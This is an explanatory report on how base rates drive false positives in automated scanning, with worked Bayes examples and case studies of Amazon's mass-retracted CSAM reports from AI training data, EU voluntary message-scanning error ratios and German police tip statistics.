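# Base rates and false positives in mandated automated scanning of AI content

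## Base rates, error rates and thresholds

Automated scanning uses software to search what people send, store, write or type to a chatbot for something a company or government wants to find. Targets include child sexual abuse material (CSAM), adults grooming children, essays that an AI wrote for a student, requests for help with a weapon, and signs that a chatbot user is about to hurt somebody. Some laws require scanning, others only permit it, and some of the most disputed schemes are still proposals. An innocent person who is wrongly flagged can lose an account, fail an assignment or be reported to the police.

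Automated scanning relies mainly on two kinds of tool. Hash matching compares a short digital fingerprint of a file with a list of fingerprints of known files, which someone has already reviewed. A classifier is a trained model that scores how likely content is to belong to a category, so it can also detect unknown material, which nobody has reviewed yet. Both make mistakes, and how much those mistakes matter depends partly on the quality of the tool but usually much more on how rare the target is.

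### One scan in whole numbers

Suppose a company scans 1,000,000 photos, and 10 of them are what it is looking for. The base rate is the share of scanned items that are real cases, here 1 in 100,000. The company has a very good detector. It flags 99% of the real cases, which is its sensitivity, and only 0.1% of the innocent photos, which is its false positive rate. So it flags about 10 real cases and about 1,000 innocent photos.

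| | Real cases | Innocent photos | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10 | 1,000 | 1,010 |
| Not flagged | 0 | 998,990 | 998,990 |
| Total | 10 | 999,990 | 1,000,000 |

The company now has 1,010 flags, and about 10 of them are right. Precision, the share of flags that are right, is about 1%. The false discovery rate, the share that are wrong, is about 99%.

Bayes' rule, a theorem from the eighteenth century, gives precision for any scan. Write b for the base rate, s for sensitivity and f for the false positive rate:

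precision = (b × s) / (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

The numerator is the share of all items that are both real and flagged. The denominator adds the share that are innocent and flagged. For the photo scan, the result is 0.0000099 / (0.0000099 + 0.00099999), or just under 0.01.

Suppose the same detector scans a million files, half of them real, perhaps from drives that police seized from suspects. It flags 495,000 of the real files and 500 of the innocent ones, so its precision is 99.9%.

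The rule is easier to see in odds. The odds that a flag is right equal the odds before the scan multiplied by s/f, the sensitivity divided by the false positive rate, which is 990 for this detector. A flag is therefore strong evidence by most standards, but if the odds start at 1 to 99,999, it only raises them to about 1 to 101. This detector's flags are more often right than wrong only when the base rate is above roughly 1 in 1,000. For half the flags in the original photo scan to be right, the company would need to cut the false positive rate a hundredfold, to about 1 in 100,000. Raising sensitivity from 99% to 100% would catch an average of only 0.1 more photos in that scan.

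Covid tests followed the same pattern. *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning* (Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel, 2026) cites an illustration from Germany's public health institute of a rapid test with 80% sensitivity and a 2% false positive rate. The share of positive results that were correct was 2.0% when 5 in 10,000 people were infected and 81.6% when 1,000 in 10,000 were infected.

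### Three questions that sound alike

Arguments about scanning often go wrong because people quote answers to different questions.

| Question | Measure | 10 real in 1,000,000 | 500,000 real in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How likely is the detector to flag an innocent item? | False positive rate | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| How likely is a flagged item to be a real case? | Precision | 1% | 99.9% |
| How many innocent items does the detector flag in all? | Number of false positives | 1,000 | 500 |

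The base rate strongly affects precision but has no effect on the false positive rate. It affects the number of false positives only by changing the number of innocent items, so when the target is rare, that number depends almost entirely on how many items a given detector scans. If the million photos held 100 real cases instead of 10, the detector would still flag about 1,000 innocent photos, and precision would rise to 9%. If the company scanned a billion photos at the original base rate, precision would stay at 1%, but there would be about a million false flags.

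A company can truthfully say that its scan flags one innocent photo in a thousand, while a critic truthfully says that 99 in 100 of the same scan's flags are wrong. The false positive rate matters to someone wondering how the scan might affect them. A reviewer or police officer handling a flag needs the precision, which is the share of flags that are correct, and whoever pays for the reviewers needs the total number of flags.

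Knowing that a tool is "99% accurate" is not enough to answer any of these questions. Strictly, accuracy is the share of all items that a tool sorts correctly. The photo scan's accuracy is 99.9%, but a program that never flagged anything would reach 99.999%. Other people use "99% accurate" to mean that a test is right on 99% of real cases and 99% of innocent ones. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) gives the example of a medical test of this kind for a disease that affects 1 person in 10,000. A patient who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill.

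The intuitive reading, that precision equals advertised accuracy, is correct when a detector is equally accurate on real and innocent items and half of the items are real. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) gives the example of an AI-text detector that is right 95% of the time on both AI-written and human-written essays. When half the essays are AI-written, 95% of the flags are correct, but when 1% are AI-written, only 16% of the flags are correct. A developer who tests on an evenly split collection will therefore see a high precision that may not hold in a real classroom.

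Schnell points out that a detector's "98% AI-generated" might be a rescaled model score, a percentile, or the fraction of sentences that look machine-written. Readers can't interpret it as the probability that a machine wrote the essay unless they know what base rate the developer assumed.

### Where the idea comes from

By the 1950s, psychologists were using base-rate arithmetic to criticize their own profession. Meehl and Rosen (1955), in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, proposed that a test is worth using only if it leads to more correct decisions than the base rates alone would. They complained that base rates were "virtually never reported", so few published tests could be checked against this standard.

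Meehl (1956), in *Wanted—A Good Cookbook*, described a test that picks out 85% of psychotic patients and wrongly picks out 15% of the others. In a clinic where 10% of patients are psychotic, it misses 1.5 of every 100 patients and mislabels 13.5, for a total of 15 mistakes. Calling nobody psychotic would produce 10. In another of his examples, a new version of a test detects 20 percentage points more of the schizophrenic patients but raises the false positive rate by 5 points. Where one patient in ten is schizophrenic, the new version finds 2 more cases per 100 patients but mislabels 4.5 more people, so it makes more mistakes overall. Meehl also knew of an outpatient clinic that had treated about 5,000 patients in eight years without a suicide, and he doubted that scoring tests for suicide risk there was a good use of time.

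These sums treat both kinds of mistake as equally bad, as Meehl acknowledged in a footnote. Per 100 people tested, the psychosis test catches 8.5 patients and raises 13.5 false alarms, so a clinician who would accept two false alarms to catch one patient should use it after all. Meehl put that ratio into the inequalities, which makes the choice of a cutoff depend on how bad each kind of mistake is relative to the other.

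Axelsson brought the problem to computing. He imagined a small office network that logs 1,000,000 records a day and suffers two break-ins, each of which leaves traces in 10 records. The base rate is then 2 in 100,000. Even a system that caught every intrusive record would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, precision falls to about 2%. Axelsson worried that a flood of false positives could lead the people watching the alarms to ignore the true ones too. Studies of operators in power stations and steel mills suggested that people stop trusting a device well before half its alarms are false. He relied on evidence from those industries because no one had run the experiment in computer security.

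### Moving the threshold

Most detectors produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which the system acts. The threshold can also be a count, such as the number of matches on one account. Lowering it catches more real cases but also flags more innocent ones. Raising it flags fewer innocent cases but produces more false negatives, which are real cases the system misses.

The best-known worked example is in the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review for the US National Academies. The Department of Energy was using polygraphs to screen employees, and the review committee asked what such screening could achieve. It imagined 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, and a polygraph better than any in actual use, with an accuracy index of 0.90 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It then set the threshold at two different levels.

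| | Set to catch most spies | Set to limit false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail the test | 8 | 2 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Loyal employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |
| Precision | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| Employees classified correctly | 84% | 99.5% |

The setting that classifies 99.5% of employees correctly lets 8 of the 10 spies through. Passing everyone without a test would classify 99.9% correctly. The committee called this an "unacceptable choice" for employee screening.

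The National Research Council considered a hypothetical polygraph test given to 10,000 criminal suspects, half of them guilty. Between 83% and 98% of those who failed would be guilty, depending on the threshold. The council also calculated the number of false positives for each true positive, which it called the false positive index, over a wide range of conditions. The base rate affected the index far more than the test's accuracy or the threshold did. The index was about 1,000 times higher at a base rate of 1 in 1,000 than at 1 in 2.

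The committee also allowed that screening might deter spies or prompt confessions, even if the test rarely caught anyone. This is a serious argument for screening, and the test's low precision does not refute it. But deterrence depends on people believing that the test works, and the committee warned that the same belief could lead officials to relax other security measures.

A better detector can reduce both kinds of error at once, but it cannot always eliminate them. Schnell uses a standard result from decision theory to set out the limit for AI text. If half of all texts are human and half are machine-written, the lowest average error rate any detector can reach is half the overlap between the two distributions of scores. With a 20% overlap, the best possible detector gets 10% of texts wrong. More or better evidence, such as a longer text, may reduce the overlap, but a cleverer rule applied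 to the same evidence won't.

### Scanning the same person again and again

All the figures so far are for a single scan of each item. A person who sends messages every day goes through the scan thousands of times. If each innocent item has a chance f of a false flag, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag in n items is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If the false positive rate is 0.1% and errors are independent, the chance that a person has at least one harmless item flagged is about 10% after 100 items, 63% after 1,000 and nearly 100% after 10,000. Someone who sends 20 messages a day reaches 1,000 in about seven weeks.

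Psychological testing has a similar problem. *Personality Assessment Inventory (PAI)*, a critique of a questionnaire with 22 main scales, notes that a cutoff that labels about 16% of ordinary people "elevated" on one scale will label a large proportion of them elevated on at least one.

In practice, errors are correlated. A classifier that wrongly flags one holiday photo of a toddler will probably wrongly flag similar photos from the same beach. Fewer people therefore get a false flag than the formula for independent errors predicts, but some people get many. The average number of false flags per person is still n × f, so it can look tolerable even when the flags fall mainly on a small group whose ordinary photos or writing resemble the target.

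A second check can raise precision. Suppose a person reviews each flag before anyone acts on it, and confirms 99% of real cases and 1% of innocent ones. Of the 1,010 flagged photos, about 10 real cases and 10 false ones remain, so precision rises from 1% to about 50%. The gain is large because 1 in 100 of the items the reviewer sees is real, compared with 1 in 100,000 of those the software scans. It shrinks if the reviewer is tired, trusts the flag, or is fooled by the same features as the software. The National Research Council noted that doctors can follow a weak screening test with a more accurate one. No such follow-up existed for the polygraph, so the committee advised using a failed test only to trigger an investigation and never as grounds for action against an employee.

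These calculations need inputs that may be hard to get. The base rate is usually a guess because nobody knows how many real cases the scan missed, though one can often put rough bounds on it. Error rates are easier to measure when there is an agreed list to test against. Wilde (2026), in *Chat control proposes one law for two problems*, argues that no one can establish an error rate in advance for unknown material, because no one can assemble a representative sample of material that nobody has identified. That may be too strong, since a developer can hold back newly reviewed files and test whether an older model would have caught them. But this test covers only material that someone eventually found.

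### Why people get it wrong, and what helps

Base-rate neglect is the habit of judging a flag by the quality of the test and ignoring how rare the condition is. In a classic 1978 demonstration, Casscells and colleagues told physicians that a disease affects 1 person in 1,000 and that the test for it has a 5% false positive rate, then asked how likely someone who tests positive is to have the disease. *Comprehension and computation in Bayesian problem solving* (Johnson and Tubau, 2015) reports that 18% of the physicians gave the correct answer of 2%, while 45% said 95%.

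It is debatable how general the habit of neglecting base rates is. Johnson and Tubau note that errors vary with how the question is worded, and that some people make the opposite mistake of answering with the base rate alone. A fair objection is that word problems are artificial. In *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments*, people supplied their own base rates while trying to judge personality accurately, and they still treated the chance of a sign given a trait as if it were the chance of the trait given the sign. Meehl and Rosen had noticed their colleagues making the same mistake.

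People find the problem easier when it is stated as counts of people. Cosmides and Tooby reworded the physicians' problem so that 1 in every 1,000 Americans has the disease and 50 of every 1,000 healthy people test positive, then asked how many of those who test positive are ill. In their study, 72% answered correctly. Psychologists disagree about why. Some hold that human minds evolved to handle frequencies, while others hold that counts simply make it easier to see that the sick people are a small group within the larger group who test positive. Both explanations support using counts to explain a detector's results.

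The 72% is unusually high, though. In *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks*, medical students averaged 7% correct with probabilities and 45% with counts. In the meta-analysis behind *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, the figures were 4% and 24%, so about three quarters of people still fail with counts. Counts may also work less well for a chain of tests than for a single test, so *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks* (Schulz, Wegwarth and Giese, 2025) tried odds as an alternative.

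Professional training does little to prevent these errors. Hefter and colleagues gave 30 physicians and 56 students eight problems stated in percentages. Between 65% and 93% of the answers to each problem were wrong, and the physicians did not score significantly better than the students. Specialists and senior doctors did better than residents, but with only 30 physicians from two hospitals, that comparison is weak evidence. Participants also rated their confidence in each answer, and when answers were weighted by confidence, the wrong ones outweighed the right ones on average.

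## Amazon's scan of its AI training data

In 2025 Amazon used software to scan billions of files from the public web for known CSAM before training its AI models on them. The software flagged 1,098,047 files. Amazon removed them all and reported them, before people had reviewed the flags, to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US nonprofit that receives such reports through its CyberTipline and makes them available to police. Amazon (2026) gave the results of the later review in a letter of 22 April to Senator Charles Grassley, the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, who had asked about its reporting. Amazon confirmed 4,376 files as CSAM and retracted the other 1,093,671 reports, having found that 99.60% of the flags were false.

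### The error rates

Precision was 4,376 divided by 1,098,047, or 0.4%. Amazon raised about 250 wrong flags for each right one.

The false positive rate is harder to estimate because Amazon has not published an exact count of the files it scanned. In its transparency report for 2025, Amazon wrote only that it had scanned "billions of pieces of publicly available content". The table therefore uses three assumed totals.

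| Files scanned (assumed) | False positive rate | Base rate, if the scan missed nothing | False positive rate at which half the flags are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 0.055% | 1 in 457,000 | 0.00022% |
| 3 billion | 0.036% | 1 in 686,000 | 0.00015% |
| 10 billion | 0.011% | 1 in 2.3 million | 0.00004% |

At 3 billion files, the software wrongly flagged about 1 innocent file in 2,700, nearly three times better than the photo scan's detector, at 1 in 1,000. Amazon's precision was still lower because real cases were about seven times rarer in its data.

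For half the flags to be right, the false positive rate would have to fall about 250-fold while the software still found the same real files. This is true however many files Amazon scanned, because there were about 250 wrong flags for each right one. The base rates in the table are minimums because they count only the files the software caught, and Amazon has not said how many it may have missed.

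### How hash matching can err this much

Hash matching comes in two kinds, and its reputation for reliability applies mostly to exact matching. An exact hash, such as SHA-256, depends on every bit of a file. Two different files almost never produce the same hash, so a match is close to proof that the scanned file is a copy of the listed one. But cropping, resizing or resaving a picture changes its hash, so the scan misses the altered copy.

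A perceptual hash is meant to survive such changes. One example is Meta's PDQ, which OpenAI's developer guide *Build with child safety in mind* lists as a matching tool. PDQ shrinks a picture to a small grayscale version and measures the broad patterns of light and dark in it. It then records 256 of those measurements as 1 if they are above the median or 0 if they are below it. To compare two pictures, the software counts how many of the 256 bits differ. A resaved copy may differ from the original in a few bits, while the hashes of two unrelated pictures would differ in about 128 on average if the bits were random.

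Whoever runs the scan chooses the largest distance that counts as a match. A distance of zero misses many altered copies, but each extra bit matches far more fingerprints: 256 differ from a listed one by one bit, 32,640 by two, and about 2.8 million by three. The fingerprints of real pictures also tend to cluster. Two pictures with the same simple composition, such as a pale figure against a dark background, can have similar fingerprints even if they show quite different things.

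The software also compares each file with the whole list, so a longer list means more chances of a false match. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, the list it shares with companies contained more than 12.1 million hashes. If Amazon compared 3 billion files with a list that long, it made about 36 quadrillion comparisons, and its million or so wrong flags would be one mistake in every 33 billion comparisons.

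Amazon deliberately set a loose threshold for its scan. The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material*, a reprint of a Bloomberg investigation from January 2026, quotes a spokesperson saying that the company uses an "over-inclusive threshold", which produces "a high percentage of false positives". Removing a harmless file matters little when there are billions of others, but Amazon also sent NCMEC a report for every file it removed.

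Errors in the list itself are a less likely cause if Amazon used NCMEC's main list, because NCMEC's analysts review a file at least three times before adding its hash. But NCMEC also offers a separate list of exploitative content, which includes pictures of identified victims that may not be illegal. A scan against that list could correctly match a file that is not CSAM.

Amazon has not said which list, tool, type of hash or distance setting it used, though it told Bloomberg that it did not scan its training data with tools from Thorn, a nonprofit that supplies much of the industry. It also has not explained how its reviewers checked a million flags. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* reports that an Amazon representative told NCMEC that the systems were "intentionally designed not to collect or retain" information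 about the underlying content. The reviewers must still have recovered enough of it to judge the flags.

### A duty to report without a duty to search

US federal law permits companies to scan but did not require Amazon to do so. 18 U.S.C. 2258A states that companies need not monitor users or search for material, but a company that learns of apparent CSAM on its service must tell NCMEC "as soon as reasonably possible", a phrase that Grassley (2026) quoted in a letter to NCMEC on 2 March. The REPORT Act of 2024 extended this duty to online enticement of children and child sex trafficking. NCMEC would like the law to require more. Coffren (2025), who heads its division for exploited children, told the Senate that platforms do not have to try to detect exploitation or make substantive reports. Use of NCMEC's hash list is voluntary, and no law specifies what a report must contain.

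Once a company scans, these rules encourage it to over-report. A company that knowingly and willfully fails to report can be fined up to $850,000 for a first offense, or $600,000 if it has fewer than 100 million monthly users. A neighboring section shields companies from most lawsuits over their reports, and there is no penalty for reporting a harmless file in good faith. The company saves the cost of checking, and NCMEC and the police have to sort out the result. Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data* notes that Stanford researchers had predicted over-reporting for this reason. Other companies besides Amazon also over-reported. NCMEC told Grassley that TikTok routinely reported content unrelated to child exploitation, and that Discord routinely reported adult material and gore.

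The law only partly explains what Amazon did. "Willfully" is a high bar, and a company that checked its matches promptly would run little risk of a fine. Amazon's photo storage service, Amazon Photos, operates under the same statute, and its human reviewers verify the matches that Thorn's Safer software finds in uploads. In 2025 it reported 21,437 images from 3,069 accounts. This was about a fiftieth of the number of training-data flags, so review took much less work, and a mistake would have affected an identifiable customer. Amazon has not published how many matches the Photos reviewers rejected, so the precision of the software alone is unknown there too.

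### Reports that NCMEC could not use

The training-data reports had low precision and were also nearly empty. Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* cites a contact at NCMEC who said they included neither the file nor its hash. Fallon McNulty, who runs the CyberTipline, told Bloomberg that the reports were "inactionable" and that her team had made this clear to Amazon. According to Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*, Amazon responded that it had told NCMEC in 2024 to expect this. Amazon also said that the data came from third parties and that it had set up a separate reporting channel so that these reports would not dilute its other reports.

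Amazon apparently did not mention how many of the reports were wrong. Pfefferkorn's contact said NCMEC learned about the false positives only in January 2026, about a week before Bloomberg published.

False reports usually do harm by wasting investigators' time on bogus leads (The Washington Times, 2026). That probably happened less here than the number of reports would imply, because the reports identified no suspect or location. For the same reason, no innocent person seems to have come under suspicion.

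The harm fell more on the 4,376 real cases, which NCMEC could not tell apart from the million others. NCMEC normally notifies the site that hosts an abuse image, and in 2025 sites removed the image an average of 2.6 days after being notified. For these files, NCMEC could not notify sites until Amazon had finished its review and supplied the web addresses it had.

### How the reports became a surge in AI-generated images

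NCMEC's reporting form has a "Generative AI" checkbox, which the technical documentation defines as marking files that the sender believes to be AI-generated. Pfefferkorn and her colleagues had learned from interviews that companies also tick it for other things, such as a user's attempt to upload known CSAM with a prompt. Amazon's training-data reports went into the same category.

In July 2025 the New York Times reported that NCMEC had received 485,000 AI-related reports in six months, compared with 67,000 in all of 2024. Amazon sent 380,000 of the 485,000. The headline was "A.I.-Generated Images of Child Sexual Abuse Are Flooding the Internet". A day later the paper corrected the story to say that the total included attempts to create such images, but the correction did not mention the training-data scans. NCMEC wrote of an "alarming increase". The press release for a Senate bill on AI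 training data cited the Times article.

Bloomberg's investigation established that none of Amazon's reports concerned AI-generated material. Pfefferkorn at first took this to mean that all 380,000 were known images of real victims, but she added the next day that many might not be CSAM at all, given the loose threshold. Grassley's letter of 2 March cited the investigation in its footnotes, yet it repeated a figure of 440,419 AI-related reports for the first half of 2025 as evidence that such cases were soaring. In April, Amazon's letter said that 99.6% of its reports for the whole year were wrong.

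Some of the corrections understated the AI-related reports from other companies. McNulty had told Bloomberg that these came in "really, really small volumes", and Pfefferkorn welcomed this as good news. But NCMEC's full-year breakdown, which leaves out Amazon's reports, includes more than 182,000 reports of people possessing, generating or attempting to generate AI-made CSAM. Over 145,000 of these involved people using AI to engage with or alter an existing abuse file without a text prompt. Only about 7,000 involved users generating or possessing AI-made CSAM.

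### What has changed since

In the April letter, Amazon said it had already added filters that "substantially reduce the false positive rate", but gave no figure. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley's Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results*, which summarizes a letter from NCMEC, by August Amazon also had people confirm detections from the public web before reporting them. The reports now also include the file and its source address. NCMEC had already noted better reports from Amazon in the first months of 2026.

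Other AI companies also scan their training data. Google and OpenAI told Bloomberg they had found possible CSAM this way and reported it. Meta said it searches and would report anything it found, and Anthropic said it searches but had reported nothing from its training data. Meta and Google also said they try to make their AI-related reports distinguishable from their other reports. Bloomberg's investigation gives no error counts for any of the four.

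NCMEC's published totals for 2025 have changed as well, though not everywhere.

| Where NCMEC published it | AI-related reports in 2025 | Amazon's 1.1 million | Reports with too little information to show AI's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blog post, March 2026 | 1.5 million | Counted, listed separately | Over 133,000 |
| Generative AI page, May 2026 | 1.5 million | Counted, listed separately | Over 133,000 |
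| 2025 CyberTipline Report | 1.5 million | Counted, listed separately | Not given |
| Generative AI page, August 2026 | Over 400,000 | Not mentioned | Over 200,000 |

The blog post was NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026), published before the retraction was public. The May version of NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* page used the same figures, but the August version dropped Amazon without explanation. The new total appears to be the old one minus Amazon's reports, and a larger "too little information" category fills most of the gap in the earlier breakdown. The annual report still counts Amazon's submissions in both the 1.5 million and the overall total of 21.3 million CyberTipline reports. The retracted reports make up about 5% of that overall total. The annual report describes them as detections of "potential CSAM" and does not mention the retraction.

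Even the revised total is hard to interpret. It is six times the 67,000 of 2024, but Amazon's AI account filed 30,759 reports in that year too. If NCMEC counted those as AI-related, removing them from the 2024 count would make the growth roughly elevenfold. However, about half of the 2025 reports do not show what role AI played. In June 2026 another senator, Ossoff (2026), asked NCMEC to define what it means for a report to have a "generative AI nexus".

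The old description also persisted after the correction. In November 2026, EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026) covered a new index from Childlight, a child safety institute. Childlight used the revised total and warned that reporting practices can make AI-generated material appear to surge. But the same index linked Amazon's 1.1 million reports to content that the company's model had found.

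## Voluntary scanning of private messages in the EU

Amazon's false flags did not identify anyone, because the files came from the public web. When a company scans private messages, every flag is tied to someone's account, and a false one can lead to that person losing the account or to police involvement. For most of the past five years, EU law has allowed message services to scan but has never required it. Companies that scan must publish their error rates. These range from 0% to 20%, while Germany's federal police find that about half the tips they receive do not describe a crime.

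### What the law permits

The ePrivacy Directive of 2002 protects the confidentiality of electronic communications. Until December 2020 it did not cover webmail or messaging apps, so companies scanned those under general data protection law alone. A revised telecoms code then brought these services under the directive, and companies no longer had a legal basis for scanning without users' consent. Regulation (EU) 2021/1232, usually called the interim regulation, created a temporary exception in the summer of 2021. Lawmakers later extended it to 3 April 2026.

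EU lawmakers meant the exception to last until they agreed on a permanent law. They are still negotiating that law, and mainly disagree over whether it should require scanning. According to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on extending ePrivacy Directive derogation fail* (2026), talks on a second extension broke down on 16 March 2026. Parliament voted against the extension ten days later, and the exception lapsed on 3 April. Regulation (EU) 2026/1881 (European Parliament and Council of the EU, *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2026) restored it in July, and applies until 3 April 2028.

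At Parliament's insistence, the new temporary regulation excludes end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read. CADE Project's *Council of the EU approves interim rules to resume voluntary detection* notes that the Council, which represents the member states, accepted this exclusion without committing itself on the permanent law.

To use the exception, companies still need a legal ground under the EU's general data protection law. Their software must limit errors "to the maximum extent possible", which the regulation does not quantify. Software that scans text may look only for patterns that suggest abuse, without working out what a message means, and a grooming detector must rely on risk factors such as a difference in age. A person must confirm suspected grooming and previously unclassified images before a company reports them. The regulation has no such rule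 for known images, so a company with some general human oversight may report a hash match that nobody has looked at.

Companies must also tell users about the scanning, let them complain, and publish a yearly report that includes the "numbers and ratios of errors (false positives)" of the technologies used. The regulation does not define the ratio. It could mean wrong flags as a share of all flags or as a share of all innocent items. In the earlier example of a million photos, the first would be 99% and the second 0.1%.

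### The error ratios that companies report

Each company interpreted the wording of the 2021 regulation in its own way. Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and Yubo, a social app popular with teenagers, reported figures for 2023 and 2024. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025) brings these figures together.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | How the company calculated it |
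|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1.14% (18 of 1,576) | 0.54% (10 of 1,834) | Flags that reviewers did not confirm, out of all flags from hash matching |
| Meta | 0.32% (11,600 of 3.6 million) | 0.12% (1,800 of 1.5 million) | Items restored after an appeal, out of all items Meta acted on |
| Yubo | 20% | 13% | Flagged cases on which moderators took no action (new images and grooming only) |
| LinkedIn | 0% (0 of 0) | 0% (0 of 0) | Account restrictions reversed, out of appeals against them |
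| Microsoft | None | None | Microsoft said it had too little data |

None of these is a false positive rate. Calculating one requires knowing how many items the software scanned, which Google, Meta and Yubo did not report.

Google's figure is a false discovery rate. Its reviewers rejected 10 of the 1,834 items that hash matching flagged in 2024, so precision was about 99.5%. The figure covers only matches with known files, which are the easiest to get right, and excludes the classifiers Google uses to look for new material. It also excludes mistakes that came to light later, such as those that led Google to reinstate 19 of the 216 accounts whose owners appealed in 2024.

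Yubo's figure is also a false discovery rate, but for the harder job of finding new images and grooming. The 87% accuracy Yubo reports for its grooming detector is precision, which does not show how many grooming conversations the software missed.

Meta counted an error only when somebody appealed and won. Users appealed against its action on about 76,900 items in 2024, and Meta restored about 1,800 of them, or 2.3%. Nobody appealed over the other 95% of the items Meta acted on, and Meta counted all of those decisions as correct. If 2.3% of them were also wrong, Meta made about 35,000 mistakes in total. That is probably too high, because people who have done nothing wrong have more reason to appeal. But some of them surely give up, and Meta also decides the appeals itself. The share of appeals that succeeded fell from 12.8% in 2022 to 4.6% in 2023 and 2.3% in 2024, and Meta has not explained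 why.

LinkedIn's 0% is zero reversals divided by zero appeals, so it measures nothing.

The European Commission's first report on the regulation, *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2023), warned that counting successful appeals "does not necessarily reflect the definition of 'false positives' in statistics". The Commission adopted a standard reporting form in November 2024, but none of the five companies used it for 2024. They argued that it had arrived too late.

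LinkedIn's figures in the first report allow a rough estimate of a false positive rate. In the second half of 2021, LinkedIn processed 8 million images and videos from the EU. It reviewed 75 of them as possible CSAM and confirmed 31, of which 25 were new. If software flagged all 75, its false positive rate was 44 in 8 million, or about 5.5 per million. Even at that low rate, 59% of the flags were wrong, because only about 4 items per million were confirmed CSAM. LinkedIn did not provide the same breakdown for 2022.

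### A measured base rate

Microsoft reported how much it scanned but gave no error ratio. In 2024 it processed 9.6 billion items worldwide and identified about 26,000 as CSAM, which is 2.7 per million, or 1 in 370,000. The same calculation gives 2.7 per million for 2023, about 4.1 for 2022 and about 2.2 for the second half of 2021.

Few companies have published a figure this close to a measured base rate for private content, but like Amazon's, it is a minimum. Base rates also differ between services. LinkedIn found one targeted image among more than 24 million items from the EU in 2024, so the targeted material was at least 60 times rarer there than at Microsoft.

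The table applies three false positive rates to Microsoft's 9.6 billion items. It assumes that the software flags all 26,000 real ones.

| False positive rate | Innocent items flagged in a year | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 billion | 0.2 | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 1 million | 9,600 | 73% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.6 million | 0.27% |

If the false positive rate were about 2.7 per million, half the flags would be correct. If it were 1 in 1,000, Microsoft would get about as many false flags every day as it finds real items in a year.

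The Commission gives an error rate of 1 in 50 billion for PhotoDNA, the most widely used hash-matching tool, based on testimony to the US Congress in 2019. The real error rate of a whole scanning system is probably higher. At 1 in 50 billion, Microsoft would expect one false flag about every five years, but it reported reversing its decisions on 34 items. The mistakes may come from the hash list, the reviewers or a looser matching setting. Independent researchers cannot easily check the tool itself because, as Wilde points out, they have no access to the database it searches and test it on substitute images instead. The industry also quotes an error rate of one in a trillion, but nobody has published a method for that figure.

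A false positive rate of 1 in 1,000 is realistic for a classifier that detects new abuse images. The Commission cites Thorn's claim that its classifier can reach 99% precision, "meaning a 0.1% false positive rate". Both figures can be true only if about 1 in 11 of the scanned files is abuse material.

Other classifiers do worse. Wilde describes internal research at the cybercrime unit of prosecutors in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia, where classifiers had false positive rates of 5% to 7% and flagged pictures of flowers. The researchers had tuned them to miss as little as possible, which makes sense for drives seized from suspects, where real cases are common, but would be unworkable for everyone's messages.

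### What reaches the police

Companies that scan messages in the EU send their reports to NCMEC, which passes them to police in the user's country. In Germany, the reports go to the Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA), whose staff check whether each one describes a crime under German law.

Of the 205,728 tips that NCMEC sent the BKA in 2024, 106,353 were criminally relevant and 99,375 (48.3%) were not, according to a joint press release from the German interior ministry, the BKA and the federal commissioner on child sexual abuse (BMI, BKA and UBSKM, 2025). In 2023 the irrelevant share was about 50.4%, based on the number of relevant tips (89,336) that the government gave in an answer published by the Bundestag (2025). It was still about half in June 2026. BKA staff had almost four times as many tips to sort in 2024 as in 2020, when the BKA received 55,635.

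Tips far outnumber the cases that result from them. According to heise's *Sexual abuse*, the BKA's president, Holger Münch, said that the office passed cases to state authorities about 16,000 times in 2024. There were about 90,000 more relevant tips than referrals, but the BKA did not drop all of these, because several tips can concern the same suspect and others contain too little to identify anyone. In Denmark, police received 10,918 reports in 2024 and opened 2,097 cases.

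Some cases that reach a prosecutor still involve innocent people. In 2024, according to Wilde, prosecutors in North Rhine-Westphalia declined to open about 2,300 investigations because criminals had hijacked the suspects' social media accounts and used them to post abuse material. A prosecutor had to read each file before dropping it. Thirteen prosecutors do this work, and in 2025 they completed about 14,800 investigations.

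In these cases, the software correctly flagged abuse material that the accounts had posted, but the error was about who was responsible. Google's method would count such a flag as correct because a reviewer would confirm the image. Meta's would count it as an error only if the account owner appealed and won. The BKA's 48.3% probably also excludes these cases, because the material is criminal.

### Why companies and police disagree

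Google rejects about one flag in 200 and the BKA about one tip in two, but they apply different tests. A company's reviewer checks whether a picture is abuse material as the company or US law defines it, while a BKA officer checks whether the whole tip describes an offense in Germany.

Differences in national law explain part of the gap. Sweden told the European Commission that some of the reports it receives do not describe crimes under Swedish law. Other countries had told the Commission the same about their own laws in 2023, including about material that showed children in exploitative situations but was not illegal there.

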